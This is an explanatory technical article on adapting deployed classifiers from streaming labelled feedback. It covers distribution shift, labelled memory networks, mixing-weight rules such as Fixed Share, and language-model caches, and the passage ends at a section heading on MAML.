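# Online adaptation of a deployed classifier from streaming labelled feedback

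## What does it mean to adapt a deployed classifier from a stream of labels?

A classifier is a program that assigns each input one of a set of labels, such as "spam" or "legitimate" for an email. Engineers usually train it once on a large collection of labelled examples, then deploy it and leave it unchanged. In online adaptation, the deployed classifier learns from each newly revealed label, or each small batch of them, so a label revealed a minute ago can affect the next prediction.

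Online adaptation works only when the true label becomes known after the prediction. It helps only when the deployment data differ from the training data in a way that recent labels reveal.

### The classifier before deployment

Most of the classifiers in question are neural networks. Such a network turns the input, through layer after layer of arithmetic, into a list of numbers called the feature vector, and a final layer turns the feature vector into probabilities. Shankar and Sarawagi (2018), in *Labeled Memory Networks for Online Model Adaptation*, write $h_t$ for the feature vector of the $t$-th input and $\beta_y$ for a second list of numbers, learned in training, that belongs to label $y$. The probability of label $y$ is then

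$$r_{ty} = \frac{\exp(\beta_y \cdot h_t)}{\sum_z \exp(\beta_z \cdot h_t)}$$

The classifier scores each label by multiplying the two lists entry by entry and adding up the products. Softmax then turns the scores into probabilities. It takes the exponential of each score, which makes them all positive, and divides by the total, so that they sum to one. If three labels score 2, 1 and 0, their probabilities are 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09, and the classifier predicts the first.

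Training sets the $\beta$ lists and the parameters of all the earlier layers. A fixed model is a classifier whose parameters stay at those values while it is in use. A system can still adapt without changing these parameters. Inputs that the network treats alike tend to have similar feature vectors, so the system can compare a new input's feature vector with those of stored inputs and use the labels of similar ones. However, the final layer has one $\beta_y$ for each label known from training, so it can't assign a probability to any other label.

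### Predict, reveal, update

After deployment, inputs come one at a time, and each goes through the same cycle:

1. The input $x_t$ arrives.
2. The classifier computes $h_t$ and gives its prediction, $\hat{y}_t$.
3. The true label, $y_t$, becomes known.
4. The adapter (the part of the system that learns during use) takes the pair $(x_t, y_t)$, along with whatever it has kept from earlier pairs, and changes how the system will treat the next input.
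5. The input $x_{t+1}$ arrives.

Each label arrives after the classifier has made its prediction for that input, so the classifier is tested on each input first and then trained on it. *A Practical Guide to Streaming Continual Learning* (Cossu, Giannini and colleagues, 2026) describes this order, usually called test-then-train in research on data streams.

Shankar and Sarawagi add that the adaptation must be fast and synchronous. A synchronous update must finish before the next input needs an answer, so the label from step $t$ already counts at step $t+1$. However, this adds the update's running time to the processing time for every input. A system that updates in the background avoids this delay, but its next prediction may use a state that is several labels out of date.

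The adapter usually has few labels to learn from. In one of Shankar and Sarawagi's datasets, built from Foursquare check-ins in New York, a user's sequence has 90 entries on average and the classifier has to choose among 8,325 venues. In another, from a European online shop, an average visit lasts 13 clicks and there are 39,481 possible labels. Thirteen examples are too few to train a classifier of that size, so the stream can only correct a model that has already learned most of the task.

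### Labels that come free, late or at a price

Nobody has to label those two datasets, because the task is to predict the next item in a sequence and the label is whatever item comes next. For example, the label is the next word a user types on a phone keyboard or the next click a visitor makes on a shop's website.

Read and Žliobaitė (2022), in *Learning from Data Streams*, argue that forecasting of this kind is the only practical case in which labels arrive automatically, quickly and with full reliability, and that online learning is futile on other real streams. But they define online learning strictly, requiring the model to update at every step. They call updating whenever labels happen to arrive incremental learning, and have no such objection to it. Their argument is therefore a reason to avoid the synchronous protocol in most applications, but a much weaker reason to avoid adaptation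 in small batches.

Elsewhere the label often exists but comes late. For example, whether a flight was on time is known only after it lands (*A Temporal Algebraic Framework for Data Stream Evaluation Under Delayed Labels*, 2026). *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) gives a delay of months to years for insurance claims and possibly years for clinical predictions. Estimates for card fraud vary widely. The same paper gives several days, assuming customers will have reacted to a false charge by then, while *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) gives 30 to 180 days for fraud and 12 to 36 months for consumer credit, where the lender has to wait for the loan to mature. *Label Delay in Online Continual Learning* (2023) represents the delay as a single number, $d$, of steps between an input and its label.

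Other labels cost money because a human expert or a larger model has to supply them. Some labels never arrive; for example, Read and Žliobaitė point out that people who ask a service for a translation do not supply the correct one.

### How the stream can differ from the training data

Distribution shift is the general term for a difference between the data a model was trained on and the data it receives in use. The joint probability of an input and its label, $P(x,y)$, can be written either as $P(x)\,P(y \mid x)$, the probability of the input times the probability of the label given the input, or as $P(y)\,P(x \mid y)$, the probability of the label times the probability of the input given the label.

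The kinds of shift differ in which factor changes. *A Survey on Self-Improving Test-Time Intelligence* (Niu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the standard definitions of the first two.

Under covariate shift, the distribution of inputs $P(x)$ changes while the rule connecting inputs to labels, $P(y \mid x)$, stays the same. For example, a bird classifier trained on daylight photographs starts to receive pictures taken at dusk, but the correct label for a robin is still "robin".

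Label shift is a change in the frequency of the labels, $P(y)$, while the distribution of inputs within each label stays the same. Suppose that 90% of patients with influenza have a fever and 10% of other patients do. If 5% of the people in a waiting room have influenza, a feverish patient has it with probability 0.32. If an outbreak raises the share to 30%, that probability rises to 0.79. A classifier tuned to the 5% share will then miss cases, even though the fever rates in both groups are unchanged.

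Concept drift is a change over time in the relation between inputs and correct labels. For example, if a classifier predicts where someone goes when they leave the office at six, the correct label changes when they move house, even though the input stays the same.

Usage of this last term varies. Read and Žliobaitė apply it to any unforeseeable change in $P(x,y)$, which would cover all three examples. Cossu and colleagues separate "real" drift, in which the same input may get a different label after the change, from "virtual" drift, which brings new kinds of input without changing the correct labels for old ones. The narrower meaning, real drift, is more useful for adaptation because it makes old labelled examples wrong, whereas in the other cases they are at worst irrelevant.

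Real streams often mix these. They can also hurt a classifier when no rule has changed. Cossu and colleagues describe a "zoom-in" drift, where the stream concentrates on a region that the training data covered thinly and where the model learned only a rough boundary. Streams can also introduce new labels. Shankar and Sarawagi trained a classifier on 250 handwritten characters and tested it on sequences that also drew on 100 unseen characters. Without adaptation, it got none of the new characters right, because its final layer could predict only the original 250.

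### Online accuracy and forgetting

The protocol brings its own measure of success. Online accuracy, also called prequential accuracy, is the share of correct predictions when the system classifies each input first and learns from it afterwards:

$$A_T = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} \mathbf{1}[\hat{y}_t = y_t]$$

The bracket equals 1 for a correct prediction and 0 for a wrong one. A system that gets 60 of its first 100 inputs right and 80 of the next 100 has an online accuracy of 70%. The early mistakes stay in the average, so online accuracy depends on how fast the system learns as well as how well it finally performs. It covers only the inputs in the stream. If dusk photographs permanently replace daylight ones, a system could lose its ability to recognise birds by day without lowering its online accuracy.

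That loss of accuracy on earlier kinds of data, caused by learning from newer data, is called forgetting. Measuring it requires a separate test set for each kind. If $a_{i,j}$ is the accuracy on kind $i$ just after the system learns kind $j$, then the forgetting of kind $i$ after learning a later kind $j$ is $a_{i,i} - a_{i,j}$. Cossu and colleagues give the example of a network that learns to recognise the digits 0 and 1, then 2 and 3, and so on in pairs. If training simply continues on each new pair, accuracy on the earlier digits falls almost to zero, because the network comes to predict only the latest two.

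Milder cases are harder to establish. In the handwriting test, MAML, a method that adjusts a network's parameters after each label, scored 59% on the familiar characters, while the classifier that did not adapt scored 63%. Shankar and Sarawagi liken this to forgetting. But the result rests on 100 short sequences with at most five scored predictions each. About 360 of those predictions would involve familiar characters, so the four-point gap could well be due to chance.

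Forgetting is sometimes the right behaviour. After the house move, a system that still remembers the old address gives wrong answers, and Cossu and colleagues accept that a model should not preserve both rules when they contradict each other. The system should forget after concept drift and remember after covariate shift, but it has no advance information about which one it is facing.

### Adapting without labels, and learning from nothing

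A large literature on test-time adaptation also changes deployed models as inputs arrive, mostly without any labels. Niu and colleagues write the general step as

$$\phi^{+} = \mathrm{Update}(\phi;\, D, F)$$

where $\phi$ is whatever part of the system may change, $D$ the inputs met so far and $F$ the feedback from outside. In unlabelled adaptation $F$ is empty, and the system has to find a substitute for the truth in its own predictions.

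The most common substitute for a true label is the model's own confidence. Tent adjusts a small part of the network to lower the entropy of its predictions, $-\sum_c p_c \log p_c$, which is high when the probabilities are spread out and low when one label dominates. For example, if the classifier's probabilities for two labels move from 0.7 and 0.3 to 0.9 and 0.1, the entropy falls from 0.61 to 0.33. This improves Tent's objective whether or not the first label is correct, which a revealed label would show. Other methods treat the model's prediction as if it were the true label, and call it a "pseudo-label". AdaNPC, for example, keeps a memory of feature vectors with labels attached and classifies by a vote among the nearest entries, much as a labelled memory does, but the labels it adds are its own predictions.

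Both approaches assume that confident predictions are mostly right. Niu and colleagues note that when they are not, the updates reinforce confident mistakes and can end in collapse. Huzaifa, Schönherr and Eisenhofer (2026) add in *WISE-ATTA* that small errors accumulate over long streams. Neither approach can, even in principle, adapt to concept drift if the inputs look the same as before. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* cites benchmark results in which detectors without labels missed such drift unless the inputs shifted too.

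In active test-time adaptation, the system requests labels for only a few inputs. Huzaifa and colleagues requested at most one label for every two batches of images and reached an average error of 57.2% on a benchmark called ImageNet-K, slightly lower than the 58.0% for an earlier method that used a label in every batch. The predict-reveal-update protocol, by contrast, provides the true label for every input.

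Classical online learning theory uses the same protocol but does not start from a trained model. In *Learning with Multiple Correct Answers* (2026), for example, a learner plays a game of $T$ rounds against an adversary who picks the inputs and the acceptable labels, and the learner gets feedback only after each prediction. The aim is to bound the number of mistakes, or the regret, which is the extra loss compared with the best fixed rule in hindsight. For a deployed classifier, the natural comparison is with the same model left unadapted.

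How urgently a classifier needs each label also depends on its starting point. Read and Žliobaitė observe that the first example of a new problem is all the learner knows about it, while the thousandth adds very little. They doubt that anyone should deploy a system with no prior data, and name a new user's personal spam filter as one of the few cases that come close to starting that way.

### Three ways to respond to a shift

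When a data stream no longer matches a trained classifier and labels are coming in, the operator has several options. The lightest is to keep the model fixed and add a labelled memory, which stores past feature vectors with their true labels. The system then blends the memory's prediction with the model's, using a mixing weight between 0 and 1 that sets how much the memory counts.

A meta-learned update instead changes parameters during use, following a rule learned earlier from many example streams or tasks. MAML is one example. Another is AURA, from *Online Learning via Learned Latent Bayesian Tracking* (2026), which first learns a compact description of how a model needs to vary, then corrects that description in a single step of Bayesian estimation. Retraining, the usual remedy in industry, produces a new version of the model as a separate job.

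| Response | What changes | When | Data needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labelled memory beside a fixed model | The memory's contents and, in some designs, the mixing weight | After a revealed label, before the next input | Labels from the current stream; some similar streams beforehand to set the mixing weight |
| Meta-learned update | Some or all parameters (MAML), or a compact learned state (AURA) | After each revealed label or small batch | Labels from the current stream; many example streams or tasks beforehand to train the rule |
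| Retraining | The model's parameters, in a new version that replaces the old | On a schedule, or when accuracy falls | A large accumulated set of labelled examples |

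## How is a fixed model mixed with a small labelled memory?

The fixed model and the labelled memory each produce a set of label probabilities, and the system averages the two using a mixing weight. Shankar and Sarawagi's Labeled Memory Networks work this way, with a small network called the combiner that sets the mixing weight. During use, only the memory's contents and the combiner's running state change.

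### How the memory scores a label

The memory is a set of cells. Each cell $m$ holds a label $\ell_m$, a vector $v_m$ of the same dimension as the network's feature vectors, and a positive weight $\alpha_m$ that grows as the system adds examples to the cell.

The system measures the similarity between a new input's feature vector $h_t$ and a cell's vector by

$$K(h_t, v_m) = \exp(\lambda \cos(h_t, v_m))$$

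The cosine of two vectors is 1 when they point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles, however long they are. The constant $\lambda$ sets how sharply similarity falls as the cosine decreases. With $\lambda = 5$, a cosine of 0.9 counts about 12 times as much as a cosine of 0.4.

The system then takes the labels one at a time. For label $y$ it looks only at the cells that carry that label, and averages their vectors and weights, with the more similar cells counting for more:

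$$w_{tm} = \frac{K(h_t, v_m)}{\sum_{m':\,\ell_{m'}=y} K(h_t, v_{m'})}, \qquad M_{ty} = \sum_{m:\,\ell_m=y} w_{tm} v_m, \qquad \alpha_{ty} = \sum_{m:\,\ell_m=y} w_{tm}\alpha_m$$

$M_{ty}$ is a summary of what label $y$ looks like in the neighbourhood of this input. The memory's probability for the label depends on how close the input is to that summary:

$$s_{ty} = \frac{\alpha_{ty}^{\delta}\, K(h_t, M_{ty})}{\sum_{y'} \alpha_{ty'}^{\delta}\, K(h_t, M_{ty'})}$$

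The exponent $\delta$ controls how much the cell weights matter. At $\delta = 0$ only similarity counts, while a larger $\delta$ favours labels with more accumulated examples.

Earlier memory networks, such as the Neural Turing Machine, had to learn to generate a search key from each input and then read from all the memory cells at once. Shankar and Sarawagi first tried such networks on online sequence prediction and got no improvement over the unadapted model. They suspect the networks had trouble learning useful keys. A network that uses labels as keys doesn't have to learn them, because the stream supplies the labels.

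The last step mixes the memory's probabilities with the fixed model's probabilities $r_{ty}$:

$$P_t(y \mid x_t) \propto (1-\theta_{ty})\, r_{ty} + \theta_{ty}\, s_{ty}$$

Here $\theta_{ty}$ is the mixing weight. It can differ between labels, in which case the mixed probabilities may not sum to one and the system has to rescale them. A label absent from training has $r_{ty} = 0$, so its whole probability comes from the memory.

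### A worked example

Suppose the fixed model gives label A a probability of 0.7 and label B 0.3. The memory has one cell for each label, with equal weights. The new feature vector has a cosine of 0.4 with A's cell and 0.9 with B's, and $\lambda = 5$.

With one cell per label, each summary $M_{ty}$ is simply that cell's vector. The similarities are $e^{5 \times 0.4} = 7.4$ for A and $e^{5 \times 0.9} = 90.0$ for B, so

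$$s_B = \frac{90.0}{7.4 + 90.0} \approx 0.92$$

With a mixing weight of $\theta = 0.5$, the probability of B is $0.5 \times 0.3 + 0.5 \times 0.92 \approx 0.61$, so the system predicts B, although the fixed model alone would predict A. The two labels tie when $0.3(1-\theta) + 0.92\,\theta = 0.5$, which gives $\theta \approx 0.32$. The system predicts B only when $\theta$ is above that value.

The result is just as sensitive to $\lambda$. If $\lambda$ were 1, $s_B$ would be 0.62, and a mixing weight of 0.5 would give B a probability of 0.46, so the prediction would be A with the same stored examples. The two constants therefore need to be tuned together.

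### Writing to the memory

When the true label $y_t$ arrives, the system first checks how clearly it beat the best wrong label:

$$\log P_t(y_t \mid x_t) - \max_{y \neq y_t} \log P_t(y \mid x_t)$$

If this gap is at least as large as a preset margin, the system writes nothing. If it is smaller, the system updates every cell that carries the true label:

$$v_m \leftarrow v_m + w_{tm} h_t, \qquad \alpha_m \leftarrow 0.99\,\alpha_m + w_{tm}$$

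If the prediction was also wrong and the label has more than one cell, the system replaces that label's lowest-weight cell with a new one that holds $h_t$ and has a weight of 1.

In the worked example, suppose that B is correct. The gap is $\ln(0.61/0.39) \approx 0.46$, so the system changes nothing if the margin is 0.3. If the margin is 1, it adds $h_t$ to B's cell, whose weight goes from 1 to 1.99. If both vectors have length 1, the cell's cosine with this input rises from 0.90 to 0.97. If the same input came again, with $\delta = 1$, B's probability would be 0.64 instead of 0.61.

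If A had been correct, the change would be much larger. A's cell would absorb the input, raising its cosine from 0.40 to 0.84 and the memory's probability for A from 0.08 to 0.59. The mixture would then give A 0.65, so a single label would reverse the decision.

The margin and the mixing weight also interact. The fixed model contributes half of the average and gives B only 0.3, so even a memory that was certain of B could not raise B's mixed probability above 0.65 here. That caps the gap at 0.62. With a larger margin, the system would write to memory every time this input came back, however many copies it had already stored.

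Shankar and Sarawagi took the idea of selective writing from boosting, a method that builds a classifier in stages and concentrates each stage on the examples that earlier stages got wrong. The fixed model is the first stage and the memory is the second, so the memory doesn't store inputs that the fixed model already classifies confidently.

The rest of the write rule comes from support vector machines, which classify an input by its similarity to a set of stored examples, each with its own weight. An online version stores each new example that falls on the wrong side of the decision boundary or too close to it. The store would soon outgrow a small memory, so versions with a fixed budget merge some examples and delete others. The write rule merges by adding $h_t$ to an existing cell and deletes by replacing the lowest-weight cell.

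Deleting only within a label protects rare labels. Many earlier designs discarded the least recently used cell, regardless of its label. Suppose such a memory has 100 cells and fills a new one at every step, and a label turns up at random once in 500 inputs. About four times in five, its cell will be gone before the label comes up again. In a Labeled Memory Network, examples of other labels can't displace it. The decay factor of 0.99 also protects rare labels, because a cell's weight shrinks only when the system writes to that cell's label.

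This protection has a drawback under concept drift. If inputs that belonged to one label now belong to another, the old label's cells keep their full weight because nothing more is written to them. The vectors also change slowly, since only the weights decay. After ten identical unit vectors have been added to a cell, adding an eleventh at right angles to them changes the sum's direction by less than six degrees. A second cell for the label would help, as it could hold the new appearance separately. But in their sequence experiments, Shankar and Sarawagi set the number of cells equal to the number of labels. If each label gets one cell, the replacement step never runs.

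### Choosing the mixing weight

The simplest mixing weight is a constant tuned on held-out data, but a constant can help on some texts and hurt on others. *Improving Neural Language Models with a Continuous Cache* (Grave, Joulin and Usunier, 2016) tested the neural cache, an earlier memory for language models, which predict the next word of a text. The model had to guess the last word of passages from novels. The results are given in perplexity, the exponential of the average log loss; a perplexity of 100 is as bad as guessing evenly among 100 words. The cache cut perplexity from 4,088 to 138 on the development set but raised it from 94 to 129 on a control set.

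The answer appears earlier in the passage more than 83% of the time in the development set, but 14% of the time in the control set. A memory of recent words is therefore very useful for the development set and mostly a distraction for the control set, so no single constant weight suits both. Grave and colleagues suggested making the weight depend on the current feature vector.

The combiner in a Labeled Memory Network does this and also uses the recent record. It is a recurrent network that carries a separate state for each label from one step to the next. At each step it receives the current feature vector and, for the previous input, whether the fixed model and the memory were each right and the probability each gave to the label. From these it computes $\theta_{ty}$. Shankar and Sarawagi also considered a formula like the one boosting uses to weight its stages by their errors, but the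 recurrent network gave better results. It also beat a tuned constant on four of their five sequence datasets.

The combiner has to be trained, though. Its developers run the whole system over labelled sequences that resemble the deployment data, processing each sequence in order, and adjust the combiner to reduce the loss. If the real stream shifts in ways those sequences did not, the learned weights may work poorly.

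Updating the weight from past losses avoids the need for such sequences. In *OTL*, Zhao and Hoi (2010) used this approach for what they call online transfer learning, with two possible labels. They keep an old classifier fixed and train a second one from scratch on the new stream. The second classifier stores the examples it gets wrong or nearly wrong and scores new inputs by their similarity to them, so it works as a labelled memory. However, this memory has no size limit, and on one stream of 1,200 examples it stored 949.

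Both classifiers start with a weight of ½. After each label, the system multiplies each weight by $\exp(-\ell/2)$, where $\ell$ is that classifier's squared error on a scale from 0 to 1, and rescales the weights to sum to one. If the old classifier's error is 0.81 and the new one's is 0.01, their weights change from 0.50 each to 0.40 and 0.60. Zhao and Hoi show that the mixture's total squared error exceeds the better classifier's by at most $2 \ln 2$, about 1.4.

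Their experiments compared this rule with a constant weight of ½, using the same two classifiers. The figures are the share of wrong predictions:

| Method | w7a (no drift) | usenet2 (drift) | newsgroup4 (drift) |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classifier alone | 2.86% | 49.33% | 42.50% |
| One classifier, started from the old one | 2.34% | 47.92% | 51.75% |
| Mixture, constant weight of ½ | 2.22% | 42.67% | 38.83% |
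| Mixture, weights from past losses | 1.87% | 34.42% | 37.58% |

The gain on usenet2 is about 99 mistakes in 1,200. On newsgroup4 it is only 15, from a single ordering of the data, which is weak evidence. The only constant tried was ½, and a tuned one might have done better.

The newsgroup4 column shows why keeping the old classifier separate helps. In the middle third of that test stream, every topic has the opposite label from the one it had in training. A classifier that started from the old one and updated it did worse than one that started from scratch, because the updates first had to undo the earlier training. A mixture can instead reduce the old classifier's weight. Zhao, Hoi and colleagues later applied the technique to drifting streams more generally in *Online Transfer Learning* (2014).

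### Why an equal mixture loses at most ln 2

A similar guarantee holds for log loss and has a short proof. Log loss is $-\ln p$, where $p$ is the probability the system gave to the true label.

Let $f_t$ be the probability that the fixed model gave to the true label at step $t$, and $g_t$ the probability from the memory. The mixture's probability is

$$p_t = (1-\theta_t) f_t + \theta_t g_t$$

Start with $\theta_1 = \tfrac12$ and update the mixing weight by Bayes' rule, which raises the weight of whichever component gave the true label more probability:

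$$\theta_{t+1} = \frac{\theta_t g_t}{p_t}$$

Now write $F_t$ for the product $f_1 f_2 \cdots f_t$ and $G_t$ for $g_1 g_2 \cdots g_t$, with $F_0 = G_0 = 1$. Applying the update repeatedly gives $\theta_t = G_{t-1}/(F_{t-1}+G_{t-1})$. Putting this into the formula for $p_t$ gives

$$p_t = \frac{F_t + G_t}{F_{t-1} + G_{t-1}}$$

When we multiply these fractions together for all $T$ steps, each numerator cancels the next denominator, which leaves

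$$p_1 p_2 \cdots p_T = \frac{F_T + G_T}{2}$$

The sum $F_T + G_T$ is at least as large as the larger of the two. Taking logarithms,

$$-\sum_{t=1}^{T} \ln p_t \;\le\; \min(-\ln F_T,\, -\ln G_T) + \ln 2$$

The two terms in the minimum are the total losses of the fixed model and the memory. The mixture's total loss therefore exceeds the smaller of them by at most $\ln 2$, about 0.69, however long the stream is. The proof assumes nothing about how the memory computes its probabilities, so the bound holds even when the memory changes at every step. The lecture notes *COS 511* (Schapire and Nadeem, 2018) give the general result that a mixture of $N$ components with equal starting weights loses at most $\ln N$ more than the best component.

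Koolen and de Rooij (2008) point out a drawback of this guarantee in *Combining Expert Advice Efficiently*. The average of $F_T$ and $G_T$ can't exceed the larger one, so the Bayesian mixture never beats the better component. A mixture with a constant weight sometimes can. Suppose the fixed model and the memory take turns being right, so that on each input one gives the true label a probability of 0.9 and the other gives it 0.1. Each has an average loss of 1.20 per input, and so does the Bayesian mixture, because its weight follows the component that was right last time. A constant weight of ½ gives the true label a probability of 0.5 every time, for an average loss of 0.69.

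A memory that contains no example of a label gives that label a probability of zero. The first time that label is correct, $g_t = 0$ and the memory's mixing weight drops to zero. Bayes' rule can never raise the weight again, so the system permanently loses the memory as a component. The fixed model has the same problem with labels that were absent from its training. The bound still holds in both cases.

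### Slow recovery after a shift, and Fixed Share

Even without zeros, the Bayesian weight can respond slowly to a shift, because it depends on each component's total loss since the start. Suppose that for 100 inputs the fixed model gives the true label probability 0.8 and the memory gives it 0.4. Each label doubles the odds in favour of the fixed model, which reach $2^{100}$ to 1. Then the data shift and the two probabilities swap. Each new label now halves the odds, so the memory needs another 100 labels to regain half of the weight. Over the 200 inputs, the mixture's total log loss is about 69 nats higher than that of a system that switched at the right moment. The mixture still satisfies the $\ln 2$ bound, because each component alone has the same total loss as the mixture.

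van Erven, Grünwald and de Rooij (2008), in *Catching Up Faster by Switching Sooner*, call this the catch-up phenomenon. They predicted the text of *The Picture of Dorian Gray* one character at a time, with one model that looked at the previous character and another that looked at the previous two. The simpler model was better for about the first 100,000 characters and built up a lead of 40,000 bits. The other model was better from then on, but the Bayesian mixture went on behaving like the simpler one until about character 310,000, when the totals drew level.

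Herbster and Warmuth (1998), in *Tracking the Best Expert*, fixed this by comparing the mixture with the best sequence of components, one for each segment of the stream. Their Fixed Share algorithm adds one step to the Bayesian update. After computing the updated weight, which we can call $\theta'$, it moves a small fraction $\epsilon$ of each component's weight to the other:

$$\theta_{t+1} = (1-\epsilon)\,\theta' + \epsilon\,(1-\theta')$$

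The memory's weight can then never fall below $\epsilon$, however poor its past predictions were. In the example above, with $\epsilon = 0.01$, the memory's weight settles at about 0.02 before the shift. After the shift, it passes one half at the sixth label instead of the hundredth. The floor also lets a component regain weight after it has assigned zero probability to a true label.

The bound for Fixed Share uses the same argument as before. The algorithm is equivalent to a Bayesian mixture over every possible sequence of components, in which a sequence with $k$ switches starts with a weight of $\tfrac12 \epsilon^k (1-\epsilon)^{T-1-k}$. So its total loss exceeds that of any such sequence by at most

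$$\ln 2 + k \ln\frac{1}{\epsilon} + (T-1-k)\ln\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}$$

For one switch in 200 inputs and $\epsilon = 0.01$, this comes to 7.3, compared with the 69 that the plain Bayesian mixture lost. Schapire and Nadeem show that the system can keep one weight per component instead of tracking all those sequences, and that each step takes about as much computation as the Bayesian update.

The best value of $\epsilon$ is the true rate of switching, $k/(T-1)$, which is not known in advance. Bousquet's *A Note on Parameter Tuning for On-line Shifting Algorithms* shows how to learn it from the stream. According to Koolen and de Rooij, the additional loss from learning the rate grows only with the logarithm of the stream's length, but the total computing time grows with its square, so each step takes longer than the last, which is awkward for a synchronous update. They also note that Fixed Share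 becomes the Bayesian mixture when there is no switching, and a mixture with constant weights when the algorithm forgets all history at every step.

Tracking can matter a lot on real data. *Drive Failure and Lifetime Simulation in the Backblaze Drive Statistics Corpus, 2013-2026* (2026) applied these rules to forecasts of how many hard drives would fail in each period. The static Bayesian mixture ended about 3 units of log loss behind the best single forecaster, close to the theoretical limit. Fixed Share beat that forecaster by 394 to 420 units on quarterly data, and by more on yearly data. Following whichever forecaster had the best record so far did worse than using the best single forecaster throughout. The study combined forecasts of counts rather than a classifier with a memory, but the weighting problem is the same.

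Unlike the combiner, Fixed Share needs no training sequences, and its bound holds for any stream. But it uses a single weight for all inputs and labels, so it can't, for example, rely on the memory for new labels and the fixed model for old ones.

### Caches and datastores in language models

Language models were a natural place to try labelled memories, since the label is the next word and no one has to annotate the text. Words also repeat within a document. Grave and colleagues note that "tiger" makes up 2.8% of the words on its own Wikipedia page but 0.0037% of Wikipedia as a whole.

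Their neural cache stores the feature vector at each position together with the word that came next. To predict, it compares the current vector with all the stored ones and adds up the similarities for each word:

$$p_{\text{cache}}(w) \propto \sum_{i:\, \text{next word} = w} \exp(\gamma\, h_t \cdot h_i)$$

Here $\gamma$ serves as $\lambda$. The system then mixes the result with the model's own probabilities, with a constant weight. On a small Wikipedia dataset, a cache of 100 words cut perplexity from 99.3 to 81.6, and one of 2,000 words cut it to 68.9.

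Unlike a Labeled Memory Network, the cache stores every word, including those the model predicts easily. It also adds up the similarities for each word, whereas a Labeled Memory Network averages them within a label, so a word that occurs ten times in the cache gets roughly ten times the probability of an equally similar word that occurs once. This suits topical words like "tiger", but also favours common words that have little to do with the context.

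*Unbounded cache model for online language modeling with open vocabulary* (Grave, Cisse and Joulin, 2017) extended the cache from a few thousand entries to millions, using approximate search to find similar entries quickly. *Generalization through Memorization* (Khandelwal, Levy and colleagues, 2019) filled a similar store with the training data itself. Its nearest-neighbour language model finds the 1,024 stored contexts closest to the current one, makes a prediction from the words that followed them, and mixes it with the fixed model's prediction. This is not online adaptation, because nothing enters the store during use, but the predictions are mixed in the same way as in the cache model.

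In their experiments, a model trained on Wikipedia had a perplexity of 34.84 on books. With a store built from books, that fell to 20.47, while a model trained on books reached 11.89, so changing only the memory closed more than half of the gap. The best mixing weight was 0.65 for this change of domain but 0.25 when the text was similar to the training data, so a weight tuned before a shift is likely to be too low after it.

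The second result is less encouraging for small memories of recent examples. Khandelwal and colleagues also added a neural cache to their Transformer, and it reduced perplexity by only about 2%, from 18.65 to 18.27. Grave and colleagues had seen a 16% drop on the same dataset with an older type of network. A Transformer can already look back over the recent text and copy words from it, so the cache adds less.

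Adding a memory can improve a model for reasons other than retrieving stored examples. *Why do Nearest Neighbor Language Models Work?* (2023) examined a memory that held only the model's own training data. Combining two different internal representations of the input, without any retrieval, recovered 55% of the improvement. Much of the rest depended on how sharply similarity fell off with distance, which $\lambda$ controls in the worked example.

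### Temporary changes to the last layer

A memory can also supply examples for a brief round of training before each prediction. *Memory-based Parameter Adaptation* (Sprechmann, Jayakumar and colleagues, 2018) stores feature vectors with their true labels and overwrites the oldest when the memory is full. For each new input, the system retrieves the nearest stored examples and takes a few gradient steps on the final part of the network to classify them better, giving closer ones more weight. A penalty keeps the parameters near their original values. The system discards the changes after making its prediction.

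A mixture averages the neighbours' labels, so if most of them are computer monitors, it favours "monitor". The temporary training instead adjusts the boundary between the classes, so even then it can classify this particular input as "television". In one such case in the paper, the neighbourhood contained eight different classes, and the adjustment raised accuracy on it from 25% to 75%.

The main test started with an image classifier that knew 500 classes and then showed it examples from 1,000. These are the accuracies after one tenth of a pass through the data, when labels were still scarce:

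| Method | New classes | Old classes |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training of the last layer | 16.2% | 71.4% |
| Memory alone | 40.0% | 62.7% |
| Mixture with a constant weight | 31.6% | 71.9% |
| Memory-based parameter adaptation | 46.2% | 68.5% |

Temporary training was clearly best on the new classes and slightly worse than the mixture on the old ones. The mixture did worse than the memory alone on new classes and better on old ones, as a single weight for all labels would produce. A label-dependent weight, as in a Labeled Memory Network, might avoid that compromise, but Sprechmann and colleagues did not test one.

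The ranking was less consistent on language modelling. Temporary training had a lower perplexity than the neural cache on one dataset (54.3 against 55.3), but a much higher one on another (56.0 against 51.3). Combining the two reduced perplexity on the second dataset to 49.4, so their benefits did not fully overlap. Temporary training also needs gradient steps for every prediction, while a mixture needs only a search and an average.

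*Representation Memorization for Fast Learning New Knowledge without Forgetting* (2021) also uses temporary gradient steps and combines them with a Hebbian update, which strengthens connections between units that are active together. It too discards the change after each prediction.

### Reading a memory and replaying it

All of these systems read the memory when they make a prediction. Much of the research on forgetting instead uses stored examples during training, in a method called replay. A replay system mixes old examples into the training batches when it updates the network on new data, so that the new examples don't overwrite what it learned from the old ones. It uses only the network to make predictions.

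If a system reads its memory when making predictions, deleting a wrong label removes that label's direct effect from the next prediction onward. In a Labeled Memory Network, this works only while the example has a cell to itself, since a merged cell holds a sum. With replay, the wrong label has already changed the parameters, and deleting the example doesn't undo that. However, a system that reads its memory to make predictions has to search it for every input, while replay doesn't slow prediction.

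Some systems need neither replay nor gradients. *MAUPITI* (2026) runs on an infrared sensor with a few tens of kilobytes of memory. It stores one average feature vector for each class and picks the class whose average is nearest to the input's features. The sensor updates a class's average with each new example and can then discard the example. This is close to a Labeled Memory Network with one cell per label and no fixed classifier.

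A fixed model can also read from a memory that stores predicted labels instead of true ones. *Retrieval Geometry Shapes Cache-Based Clip Adaptation* (2026) adds an online memory to CLIP, a model that classifies images by matching them to text descriptions. As in the labelled case, the model stays fixed and the system reads the memory before adding the new image. But it stores each image under the model's own predicted label, as AdaNPC does.

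A fixed model also keeps feature vectors stored on the first day comparable with those from the latest input. If the network's parameters change, new inputs get different feature vectors, and comparing them with the stored ones becomes less reliable. A system that updates the network must either keep the original inputs so it can recompute the stored vectors, or do without stored vectors.

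## How do meta-learned parameter updates work, and how do they compare with a labelled memory?

A system that updates the network gives up that stability, but it can change how the network handles every input, including kinds of input for which it has no stored example. Training a network by ordinary gradient descent takes thousands of small steps, while a stream may supply only 13 or 90 labels. Meta-learning addresses this before deployment. Developers run an update rule on many example tasks or streams and train whatever the rule depends on until a few labels produce a useful change.

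### MAML: learning where to start

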